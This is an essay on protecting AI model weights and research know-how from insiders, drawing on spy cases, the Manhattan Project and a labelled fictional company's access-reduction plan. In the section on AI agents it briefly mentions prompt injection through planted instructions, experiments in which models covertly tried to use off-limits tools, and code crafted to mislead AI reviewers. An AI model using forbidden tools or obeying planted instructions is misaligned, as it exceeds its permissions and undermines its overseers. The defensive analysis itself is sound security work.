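- **Social proof.** In an unfamiliar situation people copy others, so an officer may mention agents who have made the same choice.

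Burkett's main example is Ames, who walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington in 1985 intending to make a single trade for $50,000. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, paid him and made no threats. He said his only concern was Ames's safety, and asked how the KGB could protect him without knowing who might inform on him. Ames then wrote out a list of almost every CIA agent in the Soviet Union. On Burkett's reading, neither money nor fear is enough to explain this. But the account of the conversation comes from Cherkashin's own memoir, and he had a motive to exaggerate his powers of persuasion.

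The example also shows the limits of RASCLS. Ames had decided to sell secrets before Cherkashin spoke to him. The six principles describe how a recruiter influences someone after contact, so they can't explain why a volunteer makes contact. The decades of experiments Burkett cites support the principles for persuasion in general, but they did not involve people deciding whether to commit a crime that could put them in prison for life.

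MICE and RASCLS can therefore help explain different stages of a recruitment. Money explains much of how Wei's case began. Consistency and liking help explain how he went from being asked to look at some ships to providing thousands of pages to Big Brother Andy.

Spies who want money may have a deeper motive. Herbig cites a psychiatrist, Charney, who interviewed three such spies and concluded that the underlying motive was usually an intolerable feeling of failure. Three is a tiny sample, but Ames later said something similar about what money meant to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure."

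### Herbig's figures

Herbig's 2017 study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offences between 1947 and 2015. She groups them by when they began, which can be long before anyone caught them.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Uniformed military | 50% | 47% | 24% |
| Government contractors | 12% | 11% | 21% |
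| Aged 40 or older at the start | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| No security clearance at the start | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Money as sole or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties as sole or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Coercion as sole or main motive | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

Most of these people volunteered, and friends or relatives recruited many of the others. Across the three groups, foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 207 people whose route into espionage is known (28%). The recruitment cycle therefore describes how a minority of known American spies began, although a service still has to handle the volunteers it accepts.

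The typical spy also became older. Among those who began spying after 1990, nobody was under 20 and only 16% were in their twenties. Young sailors selling manuals were more typical of the 1980s, when many enlisted men tried to sell secrets and failed.

Of the 62 people across all three groups who had no clearance when they began, only five simply stole classified material, as Jeffries did. Another 21 had an accomplice with access, 16 passed information that wasn't classified, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets from an earlier job. Herbig attributes the doubling in the share of contractors, probably correctly, to the government's hiring of many more contractors with clearances after the attacks of September 2001.

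Blackmail was the main motive for five of the 209 people, and all five began spying before 1980. This is consistent with Burkett's low opinion of coercion as a recruitment method.

Herbig's table lists money among the motives of 37 of the 67 people in the most recent group, or 55%. In her summary she puts the figure at 28%, but that is money's share of all the motives recorded, and many people had more than one. Even so, 68% of the group received no payment, in some cases because the FBI intervened before they were paid.

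### How far the figures can be generalised

PERSEREC's researchers worked mostly from press reports, court papers and books, so they could count only spies who had been caught or identified. The count also keeps changing as old cases surface. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) listed 150 people, and *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) listed 173. Some of the 36 added for the 2017 study had begun spying decades earlier. The apparent fall in long spying careers may partly reflect this delay in discovery, since someone who began in 2010 and was still undiscovered in 2015 could not be counted.

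Volunteers like Jeffries are also more likely to be caught than people whom a foreign service has chosen, trained and told to keep quiet. The FBI watches the embassies and offices that volunteers are likely to contact, and it runs stings in which its agents pose as buyers. The true share of recruits may well be higher than Herbig's figures suggest, though nobody knows by how much.

Changes in what prosecutors pursue also affect the trends. Classic espionage, passing controlled national security information to a foreign government, accounts for 94% of the oldest group and 78% of the most recent. The rest of the recent group includes leakers such as Edward Snowden and people who broke export-control laws. Some of the rise in offenders without clearances comes from counting more kinds of offence. Researchers had to infer motives from written sources, often from what the spies said after they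 were caught, and Herbig calls those judgements subjective.

The sample is also American and begins in 1947, so it leaves out the people who passed atomic secrets from Los Alamos during the Second World War and the West German secretaries whom East German agents courted. Romance might look like a more important recruitment method in a comparable study of West Germany.

Herbig's data include spies but not the people in the same jobs who never spied. Employers therefore cannot use the data to estimate the base rate they would most like to know, which is the share of clerks, technicians or engineers who will ever spy.

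## Which counterintelligence lessons hold for AI companies

Spy cases suggest six lessons for protecting secrets from staff. Most of the cases come from governments, which can vet people, read their mail and imprison them, so some of the lessons may fail at a company without those powers. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, is a useful test of the lessons because, much like AI companies, it was in a hurry and depended on scientists who were used to talking freely and were hard to replace.

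### Rank is a poor guide to access

This lesson applies to AI companies almost unchanged. Walker and Jeffries could take secrets because of the tasks they performed, and so could some of the atomic spies. David Greenglass was an Army sergeant at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and Theodore Hall was the laboratory's youngest scientist. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also refused to grant access on rank alone. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, nobody was to see secret information "solely by virtue of his commission or official position", and the rule covered members of Congress.

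The lesson depends on access being based on a person's task rather than their job title. AI companies generally work this way, and a systems administrator may be closer to the weights than a vice-president. Alfozan was an engineering lead but had no right to enter the room he allegedly bugged. Seniority still matters in one respect, because a junior administrator may find it hard to refuse a director who asks for an exception.

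### Many spies turn after they are hired

Wei already had his clearance when a Chinese officer contacted him. In October 1942, a leading West Coast Communist advised a party member to keep his job at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, part of the atomic project, so that he could learn about the secret research.

A check on the Berkeley man's politics might have caught him at the start, but a check strict enough to exclude him would also have excluded J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother were former Communists. An Army investigator suggested replacing him as one option. Groves judged him loyal and in July 1943 ordered his clearance "without delay", because he was essential to the project.

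This lesson matters only if people stay long enough for their loyalties or circumstances to change. AI staff may not stay for decades, but Ding had been at Google for about three years before the first alleged upload, and Alfozan had been at OpenAI for about fourteen months when colleagues found the recorder. These gaps don't prove that either man was honest when he joined. An employee's access can also change. An engineer hired to build a product may later move to the team that trains the model, and the check made at hiring is little help in deciding whether to allow the move.

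So the lesson holds as a reason to add later checks, but companies still need the first check to catch planted candidates.

### Compartmentalisation limits losses

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security". Under the Manhattan Project's regulations, people could have only as much secret information as their jobs required, and managers had to organise staff into small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. The Army also applied compartmentalisation beyond the laboratories. It split up factory blueprints so that no one could infer much about the whole project, and told plant managers to spread their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. When the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories needed to exchange results, Groves and the two directors agreed in writing which subjects the laboratories could share, who could share them and how.

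The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* says that inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer opened written material to anyone who could work more effectively with it, and held a technical colloquium that soon became weekly. Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. The Nuclear Museum describes this openness as an exception for the leading scientists and says it stayed "inside the fence".

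Two scientists at Los Alamos, Hall and Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design without knowing about each other. The colloquium was not necessarily to blame. Soviet agents also found sources at Berkeley and Chicago, and the material from Los Alamos may have been the most useful because the bomb's designers worked there. Compartments cannot stop people from passing on what they need to know for their own jobs, and Fuchs's job required him to know a lot.

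People who worked on the Manhattan Project disagreed about whether compartmentalisation slowed it down. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that if the relevant facts had not been kept in separate compartments, the project's scientists could have realised eighteen months earlier that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs. Edward Condon, another physicist, left Los Alamos after a month and compared the policy to working "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck conceded after the war that the Army had been right to be unrelenting, but said that the policy had wasted a great deal of talent and time. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, thought that it had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Szilard's estimate of eighteen months is the opinion of one of the policy's loudest critics, and it can't be tested because there was no second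 project without compartments to compare.

An AI company has to protect both its model weights and its research know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, drawing on 20 experts, point out that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, but its know-how, which they call algorithmic insights, is spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An employee can explain some of the most valuable ideas in a few sentences at a party. In October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a security start-up, said it had broken into Anthropic's internal chat and reached channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic user records.

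Compartments limit how much know-how one person can leak, because someone on one research team gives away only that team's part of the work. They don't limit the loss of weights in the same way, because anyone who can copy the weight file can give away the whole model. Restricting access to the file reduces the number of people who could cause that loss, but not the size of the loss.

Restricting access to weights interferes less with research than restricting know-how does. Many scientists can work on a model without being able to take the file away, but restricting know-how means restricting what scientists read and say to each other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of protection for insights, as well as five for weights. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with lists of authorised people, and level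 4 separates them cryptographically, so that even a planted employee should reach only one area of research. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments. The researchers admit that this is particularly hard in AI, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas, which is the same problem Szilard complained about.

AI tools create a security risk that Groves didn't face. A coding assistant with broad access to a company's files may show restricted material to an employee who isn't allowed to see it, even if neither the employee nor the company intended this.

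The lesson holds for weights, and applying it to them hinders research less than it did for Groves's scientists. It also holds for know-how, but applying it in full might badly slow a company's work, so it may make sense to protect the two differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights.

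### The dispute over secrecy and speed

Some former staff say AI companies have put speed first. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with executives and the board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some of those staff came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

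Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, raised similar worries in a 2023 memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company's internal messages that year. The intruder had reached a forum where staff discussed OpenAI's technology, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024). OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, reasoning that the intruder had taken no customer data and seemed to have no government ties.

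OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, which he attributed to his warnings. Portfolio's *Hiába takargatták, fény derült az OpenAI kényes titkára* (2024) reported that a spokeswoman denied this, saying OpenAI valued the concerns he had raised but disagreed with claims he had since made about its work. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relayed a report that the company had dismissed him and a colleague for allegedly leaking information, though it was unclear what information.

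OpenAI also rejects the broader charge. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate code stores with strict access controls. One of Reuters's sources said that an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August 2026. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a security sprint involving more than 250 people. According to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Futurism, the company has also reduced the number of employees who can see sensitive work and limited where they can discuss it, a practice it calls "information tenting".

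These accounts don't directly contradict each other. Many of the complaints concern earlier years, and most of the replies describe recent effort without showing that the defences work. Some of that effort also has a different purpose. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to added urgency in strengthening safeguards, but these are mainly for monitoring and containing the models themselves.

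Companies would probably spend too little on security, whatever their intentions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that a company would suffer only part of the harm from a compromise of its systems, and that a company that invests heavily in security alone loses ground to rivals that don't. This makes DePue's claim plausible but doesn't prove it.

There is also a serious case for openness. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep an open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them have new ideas. Groves called speed "paramount" and put it ahead of security when he decided whom to clear. A company that does the same is not necessarily negligent, though Groves also had undercover agents in his laboratories.

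The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that security was necessary and that strict measures would be disruptive, whether they favored those measures or stressed the disruption. They disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justified it. This question is easier to answer for model weights, because the strictest limits can apply to a file rather than to staff conversations.

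### Long-running spies give investigators many chances

A spy who works for years has to keep copying, meeting and communicating, and any of these can lead to discovery, but investigators may still not catch him in time. Counterintelligence agents had noticed the leaks at Berkeley by February 1943, about four months after the advice to the party member there. At Los Alamos, they learned of the spying only in late summer 1945, when the war was over. The National Counterintelligence Center says that Fuchs went on passing information from time to time until his arrest in early 1950.

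The lesson works best when a spy delivers secrets gradually and the foreign service needs him to continue. Theft of model weights may meet neither condition. A thief who has a complete copy of a finished model never has to touch the company's systems again, so the lesson stops applying to that theft once the copying ends.

The remaining chance to detect an insider comes before the theft, because someone without direct access may have to explore, ask questions, obtain permissions or try more than once. In the Alfozan case, security cameras allegedly showed him near the conference room about 12 times in a month, according to ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*. After the device was discovered, OpenAI put a camera in the room, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. Staff also opened a bag he had left unattended and found a second, similar recorder. If the allegations are true, his repeated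 visits gave the company far more evidence than a single visit would have.

A company can also slow the copying itself by strictly limiting how much data can leave its network. A theft that might have taken an afternoon then takes weeks or months, which gives investigators some of the chances they would have had to catch a traditional spy. The lesson from traditional spying applies more fully to the theft of research know-how, and to a foreign intelligence service that wants each new model as it appears, because the insider has to keep delivering.

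### Clearances and secrecy law bind staff

The wartime Army could do things to its staff that no company can. Everyone on the atomic project needed a clearance. At Los Alamos the Army censored personal mail, listened to some long-distance calls and, until the autumn of 1944, let residents leave the area only in emergencies. After agents identified the spies at Berkeley, the laboratory dismissed them and the Army drafted those it could into harmless posts where it could watch them. The Army posted one man dismissed from the Chicago laboratory, a reserve officer, to Canada. When security officials found that he had taken secret papers with him, they had his baggage searched and sent him to the Pacific.

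Even so, Fuchs and Hall spied, and less serious lapses were routine. According to the Department of Energy, patrols at Los Alamos confiscated about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up. Scientists could also be cleared despite security officers' doubts. Groves later wrote that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared Oppenheimer. An AI company would face the same pressure to make an exception for a brilliant researcher whose background check raised concerns.

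AI companies mostly have to rely on contracts, dismissal, lawsuits and the ordinary courts. Ding received less than a year in prison for stealing trade secrets, and Wei received more than sixteen years for espionage. The crimes were different, so the gap doesn't show that either sentence was wrong, but an engineer considering theft would notice it. Many employees could also move abroad, out of easy reach of American courts, as Alzabarah did in the Twitter case.

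Nevo wants US government agencies to develop screening for AI staff who can reach sensitive systems. He says this may require changes to employment law, and cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. He also wants key people in the industry to receive clearances faster so that the government can share classified warnings with them. This would help companies understand the threat, but would put few of their staff under government secrecy rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require cleared personnel, or an equivalent check, only at level 5, and call such vetting an imperfect defence against planted employees.

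This lesson therefore applies poorly to AI companies. A company still needs confidentiality agreements and should enforce them, but it should expect the law to deter its staff less than it deters a sailor or an intelligence analyst. It needs to rely more on limiting what each person can access.

### Low pay makes junior staff cheap to buy

The small sums that tempted Jeffries and Wei matter to people who earn or own little. They would not interest someone in Li's position, who according to xAI had sold millions of dollars' worth of shares. Rongshu offered Ding a senior job instead.

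Contractors are a closer match for the historical cases. People who rate a model's answers, guard a building or maintain cooling equipment may earn an ordinary wage and own no shares in the company whose secrets they work near. Jeffries also worked for a contractor. The comparison is an inference, since there is no public case of an outsider bribing an AI company's contractor to help steal weights.

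Well-paid engineers can still be bribed. In RAND's attacker classes, a leading state institution has up to $10 million for a standard operation and up to $1 billion for a top-priority one. Either budget could cover a bribe that would tempt a rich engineer. Engineers whose wealth is in shares that are hard to sell may also struggle to pay an urgent debt. But the lesson that insiders can be bought cheaply doesn't hold for salaried engineers, because a recruiter would probably have to offer them a great deal of money or something else they want, such as a company of their own.

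### Conviction as a motive

Some people will take the same risk without being paid. During the Second World War, Soviet agents recruited American Communists and sympathisers by telling them that their government was delaying victory by withholding information from an ally. Many recruits could believe they were helping to defeat Germany. Herbig's data show a recent rise in divided loyalties of this kind.

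An employee of an AI company might act out of a conviction that everyone should be able to download the most capable models. That employee would publish the weights instead of selling them, so investigators would have no buyer, payment or handler to find. This danger is plausible, but no public case involves an employee of a leading developer.

Staff alarm about a company's conduct is much easier to find. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, saying they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni said the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator the company had brought in to investigate an incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Their letter said Balesni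 had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Neither side has suggested that the three took weights or worked for a foreign government.

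Strong views are also far too common to identify a thief. Before she lost her job, Wang wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, she guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. Even if her percentage is wrong, an insider-risk programme that treated such views as a warning sign would put more than a thousand people under suspicion, nearly all of them presumably innocent.

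An employee who thinks the company will punish honest objections has more reason to take documents to someone outside. The three researchers OpenAI fired wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reporting channels and whistleblower protection at level 2, well before they ask for formal compartments or behavioural monitoring.

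## Listing who can reach the weights and reducing their access

Limiting what each person can reach takes constant work, because access tends to grow by itself. People change teams and keep their old permissions, and an engineer who needed a checkpoint for one afternoon may still be able to open it a year later. A company can find out who has access, and reduce it, in eight steps:

1. Find every copy of the weights.
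2. List every person, service account (a login used by software) and AI agent that can read, move or alter a copy.
3. Add everyone who could grant themselves that access.
4. Move the copies into as few places as possible and delete the ones nobody needs.
5. Remove standing permissions, so that people ask for access when they need it.
6. Require a second person to approve each request.
7. Cap the data that can leave the systems holding the weights.
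8. Review the list regularly.

A company that buys an approval system before it has listed every copy of the weights will protect only the copies it already knows about.

An invented AI company, Northmere, illustrates how much work the procedure takes. It has 4,000 employees and 1,000 contractors. After step 3, its list has 600 people with some route to the weights, or 12% of its workforce. By the end of the procedure, the list has 40. Northmere's figures are made up, and a real company would have to measure its own.

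### Finding the copies

Northmere asks each team where it keeps weights, then searches its storage in case they forgot any. Weights are easier to find than documents because few other files are as large. Northmere finds 180 sets of weights, six of which belong to models on sale. The rest are checkpoints, fine-tuned experiments, backups, and copies someone made for a test that ended last year.

Some copies may be outside the data centre. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected this to become less common.

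RAND's table of controls for model weights includes a central inventory, but only of "production" models, meaning those in use. Read literally, that would leave out most of Northmere's 180 sets, including late checkpoints that are nearly as valuable as the finished models. The table also recommends regular backups, which protect against losing the weights, but each backup is another copy to guard. Northmere therefore records an owner, a purpose and a deletion date for every copy, including backups.

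### Listing people, accounts and AI agents

For each copy of the weights, Northmere lists who can read it, who can move it and who can alter it. People who can only alter the weights belong on the list too, because they could sabotage them.

This identifies 310 people who can open a weight file directly. Another 290 could gain access in one or two steps, though many of them have never thought of themselves as having access to weights. An administrator of the login system could add herself to a group that has permission. An engineer who maintains the program that loads the weights could change what the program does with them. Someone who can reset a colleague's password can, in effect, use that colleague's access. Northmere follows each chain of permissions until it reaches people whom nobody else can overrule.

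Tracing these chains is the kind of tedious search that AI models are good at. In *The Defender's Window*, a 2026 post about OpenAI's defenses, co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company uses its models to look continuously for possible attack paths, including accounts with too many permissions. He gave no figures for what they had found.

No person logs in as a service account such as "backup-system", so Northmere finds out who can use each account's credentials and counts those people as having the account's access. It also gives each account a named owner, who has to explain every year why the account still exists.

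AI agents complicate the list further. An agent that runs under an employee's login has the same permissions as the employee, but it extends the employee's reach because it can use permissions the employee didn't know about or didn't have time to use. For example, an engineer who is allowed to read ten million lines of code might look at a few thousand of them in a year. Her agent can search them all in an afternoon, and may find a forgotten credential or a description of how the storage systems work.

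OpenAI's shared code store gave staff this kind of broad access. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters, in the report carried by NDTV, that research documentation had also accumulated on GitHub and Slack. OpenAI and one of the five people said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

If an agent uses an employee's login, its actions are recorded as the employee's, so an investigator may be unable to tell which of them opened a file. An outsider might plant instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads, and so use the employee's permissions without recruiting the employee. The agent may also go beyond what anyone asked for. Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models covertly tried to use tools that were off limits to them, but they caution that models will not necessarily behave this way once deployed.

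Broad permissions help outsiders too. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The attack didn't require any employee to be disloyal. A company can therefore use its access list to identify both the people it has to trust and the accounts it has to protect.

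Northmere finds 25 agents that can reach the weights, all running under staff logins. It gives each agent its own identity, so that records show whether the agent or the employee acted. Each agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and never more than the person who started it has. No agent may approve a request for access.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies, published it in March 2026. The draft would let AI models run research experiments only in confined environments, separate from the systems that hold the weights. It treats misaligned models as a form of insider threat but leaves measures designed specifically for them to later versions.

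### Cutting the list from 600 to 40

Northmere deletes 130 of its 180 sets of weights and moves the other 50 into two secured storage systems. It then removes people's standing permissions, group by group, and gives them another way to do their work.

| Group | On the list before | On the list after | What the others use instead | Hours lost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who train and fine-tune models | 220 | 12 | A queue that runs reviewed training code for them | 208 |
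| Interpretability and evaluation researchers | 60 | 4 | An interface that returns the values they request | 168 |
| Engineers who run the public API | 110 | 8 | Reviewed software releases, with no direct login to servers | 51 |
| Storage and server administrators | 70 | 10 | Machines that keep the weights encrypted | 60 |
| Administrators of logins and security systems | 30 | 6 | Permission changes that need a second person | 12 |
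| Contractors, including data-centre technicians | 80 | 0 | Encrypted disks, and escorts in the server room | 40 |
| People with leftover permissions | 30 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 40 | | 539 |

The 40 who remain have no standing access either. They are the people who may ask for it.

Researchers lose the time through small delays. When a training run went wrong, a researcher used to open the latest checkpoint and look. Now he submits a diagnostic job and waits, and Northmere estimates that he loses an hour this way in an average week. An interpretability researcher loses three hours, because she can't yet do everything through the interface that she used to do with the file. Together the two research groups lose 376 hours a week, the working time of about nine full-time researchers out of 280, or 3.4%. The losses will be much higher in the weeks before a release, when people most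 want exceptions.

Northmere can take 134 people off the list by removing access from contractors, login administrators and people with leftover permissions. This would take 52 hours of staff time a week, none of it research time, and the people with leftover permissions would lose nothing. Northmere should make these cuts first, partly because it needs some early progress before it asks researchers to give anything up.

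Interpretability researchers lose the most time per person when their access is cut. The 56 of them make up about a fifth of the researchers who lose access but account for 45% of the lost research time. If a better interface cut their loss from three hours a week to one, Northmere would save 112 hours a week, or nearly three full-time researchers. If six engineers spent six months on the interface, it would save as much time as they spent in a little over a year. A company that won't fund the interface will probably end up giving these researchers the file back.

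Thiergart warned in her 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in government would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Northmere's access cuts are milder. Its researchers can still read and debate one another's results, but they can't take a copy of the model.

Nevo's 2024 calculation shows roughly how much cutting access from 600 people to 40 reduces the risk of a leak. Suppose Northmere is 99.9% sure that each person won't leak the weights, and that they decide independently. The chance that nobody leaks is then 55% with 600 people (0.999^600) and 96% with 40. This exaggerates the benefit, because many of the 600 could have helped with a theft but not carried it out alone.

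Five people can't cover nights, holidays and illness while also approving one another's requests, even though a list that short would look safer still. A short list would also show anyone trying to recruit an insider exactly whom to approach, so Northmere keeps the names confidential.

### Keeping weights from a machine's administrators

Sixty of Northmere's administrators come off the list of people who can reach the weights, even though they still run the machines that hold the weights. Ordinary encryption alone can't take them off it. Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model, and whoever administers the machine can normally read its memory.

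Confidential computing can prevent even those administrators from reading the weights. The chip that runs the model decrypts the weights only inside a protected area that the rest of the machine can't read. The draft SL5 standard sets out how this should work. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it records which software it is running and signs that record with its key. Before sending the weights, the sender checks the signature to confirm that the chip is genuine and its software is authorised. The chip then blocks the host machine from its memory, decrypts the weights and runs the model. Before giving the host access again, it encrypts any confidential data that has to leave the chip.

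Commercial chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends partly on the host's main processor, so the AI chip can't provide it alone. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, which is a problem for a company worried about technicians in the server room. The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while the chip calculates with them, and someone with the right equipment might be able to access them there.

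Software can also leak data when someone combines individually authorised operations in an unexpected way. The draft mentions two possible remedies. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which a company doesn't have to trust the main processor. The other is to run only larger, pre-checked blocks of operations. According to the draft, new security features take years to reach a chip, so a company has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing it.

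Even perfect hardware would require trusting the people who can authorise software for the chips or release the decryption keys, because they could expose the weights. Northmere counts these people among its 40. It also records that this total depends on the chips' isolation. If that failed, the 60 administrators would again have a route to the weights, and the list would grow to 100 people.

### Requiring a second person

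Edward Snowden gave journalists classified documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in 2013. Pistillo and colleagues list him among insiders whose jobs gave them authorised access. He was a contractor working as a systems administrator, and administrators can often open files they have no need to read. Within weeks of the leak, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule to prevent systems administrators from acting alone, as Snowden had been able to do.

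Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar rule for model weights. An employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person must authorise the request at the time, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic argues that this makes someone who takes over one account less likely to reach the weights. It also leaves investigators with fewer accesses to examine, each with a stated reason.

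In theory, requiring two people to act together greatly reduces the risk of theft. If each of Northmere's 40 people has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being willing to steal, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one is willing is 3.9%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 0.08%, some fifty times smaller. But this calculation assumes that both people must be willing to steal, when often a thief needs only an inattentive colleague.

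If each of the 40 makes three requests a week, that is about 6,000 a year, and perhaps none of them is malicious. Even if one is, an approver who approves everything will be right about the other 5,999. Checking properly takes about ten minutes per request, or 20 hours a week across the company, and approvers will start skipping the checks once they notice that they never find anything wrong. Northmere's best remedy is to reduce the number of requests by automating the tasks that most often prompt them. It also chooses approvers from outside the requester's team and requires each request to name the file and the operation, so "debugging" is not an acceptable reason.

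Emergencies create another gap. Northmere keeps emergency accounts that skip approval because, if the public API fails at three in the morning, it can't wait for a second person to wake up. The main security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes managing emergency accounts among its controls. Under the catalogue's guidance on two-person approval, which the draft SL5 standard reprints, organisations should weigh the danger of delay when safety requires an immediate response. An outage at a chatbot company rarely threatens safety, though it will feel urgent to the engineer on call. Northmere's emergency accounts alert the security team as soon as someone uses them and expire after an hour, and two people review each use the next day. If engineers use the accounts every week, they are routinely bypassing the two-person rule.

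Collusion is the third way such a rule fails, and it can be as simple as a favour between colleagues. While Ding was in China, a colleague at Google scanned his badge for him simply because Ding asked. A request to approve something quickly before a meeting would sound just as harmless. NIST's guidance suggests rotating approval duties, so that a thief can't count on a friend being the approver. Northmere's system picks the approver at random from those on duty, which also spares junior staff from having their own director ask them for a favour. Random selection offers less protection against an intelligence service patient enough to recruit several people.

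The draft SL5 standard also requires one of the two people to be from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It says the two-person rule matters particularly because private companies can't vet their staff well enough to guard against sophisticated adversaries. It suggests enforcing the rule by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither can act alone even if someone tampers with the approval software.

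Finally, the rule has to cover indirect ways of reaching the weights. If Northmere required two people to read a weight file but only one to change the program that reads it, a thief could get around the rule by changing the program. Anthropic says it requires additional reviews for some code changes. To keep engineers productive, it also uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine ones. That is reasonable for minor changes, but Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to mislead an AI reviewer. Northmere lets AI models point out problems but counts only humans towards the required two people.

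### Capping the data that leaves

Egress limits, which cap how much data can leave a network, slow the theft of weights because the files are so large. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 1-gigabit-per-second connection can move it in about 2.2 hours. If Northmere caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, the same copy takes 100 days.

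The time needed to copy the model out depends on how the company stores it. The copy takes 200 days at two bytes per parameter, but only 50 at half a byte, which gives a rougher version that may still work well. Northmere should base the cap on the smallest version a thief would want. The cap must also apply to all its connections combined, because ten connections limited to 10 gigabytes a day each would let the terabyte out in ten days.

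Slowing a theft of the full model to a hundred days only helps if someone notices before then. xAI says it discovered Li's alleged copying about two weeks later. At 10 gigabytes a day, a thief at Northmere could take 14% of the model in that time. Prosecutors said Ding's uploads continued for almost a year, which at the same rate would be long enough to take three complete copies of Northmere's model.

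The right cap also depends on how much data has to leave for legitimate reasons. A token of English text takes up roughly four bytes, so 10 gigabytes a day is about 2.5 billion tokens, plenty for most research. But if Northmere's customers receive 100 billion tokens a day, those answers alone come to 400 gigabytes, and at that rate a terabyte can leave in two and a half days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap assumes a model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they say a company has to use other controls if it isn't. They suggest processing more data inside the protected area, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning and sending out only the answer. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart left open whether companies could keep running models for users at SL5 at all.

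Northmere therefore sets the low cap on its training and research systems, where it keeps most of its copies, and a higher one on the servers behind its API. It watches those servers more closely and stores only finished models on them.

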